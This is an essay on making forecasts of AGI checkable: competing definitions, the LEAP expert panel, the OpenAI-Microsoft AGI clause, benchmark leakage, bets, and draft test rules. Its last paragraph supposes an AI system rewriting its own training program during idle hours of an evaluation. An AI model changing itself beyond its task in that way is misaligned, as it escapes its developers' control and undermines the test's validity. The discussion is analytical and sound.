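In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they think people usually demand too much of such a system. In their view, errors and gaps shouldn't disqualify a machine, because nobody knows everything or masters every task, and people have false memories too.

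They arranged the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary science, which they don't require because hardly any people achieve it. They thought the best language models had already reached the first two tiers.

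The argument is a good reply to anyone who says AGI must be perfect, but it is much weaker evidence for minimal AGI in Legg's sense. Whether a system meets his definition depends on its weakest ordinary ability, and neither a convincing conversation nor a gold medal shows whether it can judge distances or learn an office job.

In a reply titled *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that general intelligence would bring high test scores but deny that high scores are enough to show it. They say AGI originally meant an ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, and that people have since weakened the term. In one of their examples, language models and people often agreed on whether a news source was reliable, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still answered confidently.

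Some of their other evidence now looks weak. They played down AI's results in mathematics as quick recombinations of known techniques, applied to isolated and sometimes merely obscure problems. This view is hard to defend now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The complaint about overconfidence is more useful to a forecaster, because someone could turn it into a test.

Other critics think that no test of behaviour could settle the matter. Commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough look-up table could give a sensible reply to anything a person typed, yet would have no intelligence. He therefore thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that we already know language models work by predicting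 the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without intelligence. He would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

It is hard to imagine a computer meeting Vannacci's standard, since engineers build computers so that their mechanism accounts for what they do. If Ann had adopted that standard, she should have given a probability close to zero. Neither objection applies to Legg's forecast, however, because he defined minimal AGI by what a system can do. Maudlin's table would qualify if it could do everything people typically can. Forecasters who care about understanding as well as performance need to include understanding in the definition.

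After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

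Forecasters could try to avoid these problems by predicting what companies will announce. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim that year to have developed AGI. Brockman's remarks show that such claims can still be ambiguous, even if they are much easier to check than AGI itself. When a journalist asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). If the Metaculus question had covered 2026, people would have had to argue about whether the personal opinion of OpenAI's president counted as a claim by the laboratory.

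### Deciding by vote

LEAP counts AGI as present once more than half of its own panellists agree that it meets the definition. An advantage over a fixed list of tests is that panellists can take account of evidence nobody anticipated in 2026 and ignore a technicality about an Atari game. A majority is also less erratic than a single judge. In the 2022 tournament, for example, Nick Bostrom's opinion was to settle one question.

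LEAP's forecasters are predicting whether a majority of the panel will vote that AGI has arrived. A forecaster who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the majority would recognize it, should answer 81%. The voters also made the forecasts, so a panellist who has said for years that AGI is decades away might be slow to admit that it has come, though nobody knows how strong this effect would be.

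They also need to agree on what they are voting on. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's article on the results sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote to the words "AGI timelines" describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. AI could easily meet the first standard several years before the second.

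An earlier LEAP question caused a more serious problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, then asked its experts to predict what percentage of panellists would say each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

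A predicted share of the vote differs from a probability. Suppose an expert gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens, and 5% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The vote share she thinks most likely is 5%, because rapid progress probably won't happen. Her average over both possibilities is 22% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%). Either would be a reasonable answer, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which she gave.

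The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the mistake in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, after another critic had raised it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute also accepted that it should have included the words "best matching" from the start.

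It did not accept the critic's main complaint, which was that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no fourth option for someone who expected less. One of its authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes. That is true, but it means the answers don't show whether an expert expects the slow scenario or almost no change.

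The AGI question avoids the mistake about percentages, because panellists give the probability of a definite event, a majority vote before 2100.

### A forecast with no definition

Some forecasts give judges no criteria to apply, like the bare "AGI 2027" in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The same list includes a more specific forecast, that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to its model. People might disagree about how to measure that, but they would know what to measure. This forecast is also closer to one of the abilities that minimal AGI requires.

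The report's makers have graded 69 forecasts since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half. Neither figure shows whether the makers are well calibrated, because they didn't give probabilities. A 48% success rate would show good calibration if they had given each forecast a 50% chance, but serious overconfidence if they had given each one a 90% chance.

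Vague wording leaves a lot to the grader's discretion. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion", and a year later it gave itself half a mark and admitted that it wasn't clear how to evaluate this. In 2023 it predicted that an AI-generated song would enter one of two top-ten charts. It graded this as correct, citing one song that it said had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany. An equally generous grader could mark "AGI 2027" correct because of Huang's remark alone. The grading normally happens in the autumn, so a strict grader would also have to decide how to treat the last months of the year.

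### Judges with something to gain

For several years, OpenAI had an agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. A large amount of money therefore depended on when AGI arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over the years. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition of AGI in its charter, based on economically valuable work, is too vague for lawyers to apply. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had a more definite test. Under that test, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100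 billion.

Accountants can check a profit, but profit is a bad measure of ability. A popular system that can't learn an office job might earn $100 billion, and a true AGI might earn less if competitors sold something similar at a low price.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel was probably the closest thing anyone had to an official judge of whether AGI had been reached, although it could act only after OpenAI made a declaration.

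It never had to, because OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. Under the current terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

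Ending the clause removed a strong incentive to get the answer wrong, but it also removed the panel and any financial consequence of saying "AGI". When Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era in September, nobody had to verify the claim. Siegler argues that "AGI" has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can use freely.

The same worry arises when much less is at stake. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, another play-money market, was to depend on the agreement of "industry experts". One would-be bettor rejected those terms because he considered industry experts biased. He had a point, but excluding everyone who works in AI would also exclude many of the people best able to spot a flaw in a test.

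### Systems that outsiders can't test

OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra formalized and checked the proof. AGI Society points out that one can't credit Astra with another system's work. For the same reason, testing Astra can't show what the best existing system can do.

This makes the date of AGI ambiguous even when everyone agrees on a definition. Suppose a company finishes a qualifying system in October 2028 and releases it in March 2029. Ann's forecast comes true if the system only has to exist, but not if the public has to be able to buy it, as LEAP requires. The company might also never announce the system. The RAND review warns that AI could advance quickly inside laboratories while outsiders see very little, and that companies hold the most informative data on how much AI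 contributes to AI research.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. If investors believe AGI is two years away, they pay for more chips and researchers, which may bring it closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular rate. The chip industry adopted that rate as a target, and Gordon Moore said the law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because any company that missed the target would fall behind its rivals.

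A forecast can also delay the event it predicts. Suppose forecasts of AGI by 2028 alarm governments so much that they restrict the training of new models, and AGI arrives in 2033. The forecasts will look wrong, and someone who checks them in 2029 will have no way to find out whether they would have been right without the restrictions.

### Better tests, and what they cost

The most basic way to make these forecasts checkable is to specify the tests, the people AI will be compared with, and the test conditions before anyone knows the results. The conditions matter as much as the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games depending on the software around it, so a forecast of "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have been right with one setup and wrong with the other.

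Tests also need to be replaced regularly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' score of roughly 90%. After that, the test could hardly distinguish between leading models. The RAND review recommends tests with new questions every month and private questions under strict control. But private questions help only if the people who keep them can be trusted. OpenAI funded the development of the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

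Independent testing would help, but it is expensive. The computing for Astra's 62.7% score cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize, and that was for one model on one set of simple games. Testers also have to test the version that customers get. Meta once entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, and it differed considerably from the model Meta had released.

### Milestones on the way

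Forecasters can also find out sooner whether they were right by predicting smaller steps. Some researchers think this is the only sensible approach, because abilities improve so unevenly that there may be no single threshold to forecast. A system that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

*Hurtling through 2026* shows how such milestones can still cause arguments. It gives a lower and a higher target for each ability. One of the higher targets is to make an original text adventure from a one-paragraph instruction, with at least ten hours of play as good as the well-regarded game *Counterfeit Monkey*. In the August 2026 review, two AI models that helped with the grading both graded this target as unmet. They graded a lower target as probably met, because several games on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The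 human forecaster suspected that people had put much more work into those games than writing one paragraph. He also thought that AI could probably meet the higher target if someone set it up properly, in which case the result would depend on whether anyone tried.

Clear milestones such as "solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad" avoid this, but they mostly test abilities that few people have. Useful milestones for minimal AGI would be everyday tasks, such as learning to handle a small firm's invoices over three months.

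The RAND review also recommends that governments decide in advance which milestones should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. That milestone would be important but hard to check, because two honest observers of the same laboratory could disagree about whether the share was 30% or 60%.

### Conditions and whole distributions

Forecasters can deal with wars, laws and deliberate slowdowns by adding a condition, as the AI Futures Project does, but the forecast is void if the condition isn't met. For example, if Ann gives AGI a 60% chance by 2028 without a pause in training and a 20% chance with one, at most one of those forecasts can be tested.

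Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. A pause is most likely if AI has already become alarmingly good, so a forecaster might think AGI by 2028 is more likely if there is a pause than if there isn't, even if she is sure that a pause would delay it. Alexander explains the same problem with elections and the economy. He reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying it with a strategy game, because a player can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with real events.

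Another improvement is to publish probabilities for several dates. Suppose a third forecaster, Cora, agrees with Ann about 2028 but is much more confident about the years just after it. If AGI arrives in 2033, their Brier scores are:

| Arrival by the end of | Ann's forecast | Ann's score | Cora's forecast | Cora's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2030 | 65% | 0.42 | 95% | 0.90 |
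| 2035 | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.24 | | 0.38 |

If Ann and Cora had given forecasts only for 2028, they would have looked identical. But the three rows all depend on one event, so they are not three independent tests. If AGI had arrived in 2029, Cora would have had the better average.

### Public bets

A bet makes two people agree on the terms before either knows who will benefit. Ann and Ben could easily agree on stakes. If Ann puts up $30 and Ben $70, Ann, who gives the forecast a 50% chance of coming true, expects to gain 0.5 × $70 − 0.5 × $30 = $20. Ben, who gives it a 10% chance, expects to gain 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $70, which is also $20. They would find it harder to agree on what result would require Ben to pay.

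Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have a public bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten quite different tasks they listed by the end of 2027. They consider success on eight to be strong evidence that a system is general. The bet is still open, and Marcus cited the ten tasks in September when he disputed Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025 has been easier to settle because the contest has a fixed set of problems, official marking and a published score for gold, and no such contest exists for ordinary abilities. Bets also attract people who look for loopholes, and someone who expects superintelligence to transform the world by 2030 may not care much about collecting $70 in 2031.

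### Rules for "minimal AGI by the end of 2028"

Ann and Ben could both sign the following draft rules, which combine Legg's search for failures with the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose.

1. **Systems.** The judges test the three AI systems on public sale on 31 December 2028 that they think most likely to pass, and any unreleased system that a company submits by then. Each system includes its usual software and tools. It may learn during the test, but its developer may not change it.
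2. **People.** The comparison group is 2,000 adults living in the United States who finished high school, chosen to match that population in age, sex and region. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and $30 an hour.
3. **Tasks.** There are 400 short tasks, 40 for each faculty, and ten unfamiliar office jobs that take three months to learn. The judges write them in 2029. Every task must be possible on an ordinary laptop, and at least 80% of the people who try it must do it acceptably.
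4. **Passing.** Fifty people try each short task and 20 try each job, and the AI makes the same number of attempts. Graders don't know who did the work. The AI fails a task if its success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the people's, and if this happens again in a second round with new people. One failed task is enough to fail the whole test.
5. **Search.** Five outside testers then have three months to find another task that meets rule 3 and that the AI fails under rule 4.
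6. **Judges.** Ann and Ben name five judges by the middle of 2027. None may have money in an AI company or have published a forecast on this question. A majority settles disputes and publishes its reasons by 31 December 2029. If no system passes, Ben wins.

The judges have to test public systems whether or not the developers cooperate. If companies could choose which systems to submit, they would submit only those they expected to pass, so the test would either be passed or not be run.

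The short tasks need 20,000 human attempts, which cost $300,000 at half an hour each. Having twenty people learn each of ten jobs for about 500 hours costs $3 million, so slow learning, which may be the last ability AI acquires, is ten times as expensive to check as everything else combined. These figures exclude the cost of the judges, the graders and the AI. An allowance of 20 percentage points is also quite generous, and halving it would take about four times as many people for the same reliability.

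The rules would settle some cases that people would otherwise argue about. Suppose a system proves famous theorems and passes all 400 short tasks. But after three months of learning to schedule deliveries for a furniture shop, it gets 40% of the schedules right, while people get 85% right. If the second round gives the same result, Ben wins regardless of the theorems.

Suppose a company finishes a system in November 2028, submits it in December and puts it on sale in April 2029. The system passes every task, and the search finds no failures. Ann wins, even though no customer could use the system in 2028. Under LEAP's rules, it couldn't have counted until April 2029. If the company had kept the system secret, Ben would have won even though the system existed.

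A system that improves itself is harder to judge. During idle hours in the three-month jobs, it might rewrite its own training program and become a far stronger model by April than it was in December. This would break no rule, because its developer wouldn't have changed it. Ben could reasonably say that the system that passed didn't exist in 2028. Ann could answer that people who learn a job in three months change too, and nobody calls them different people. The judges could vote, but the six rules give them no basis for choosing.
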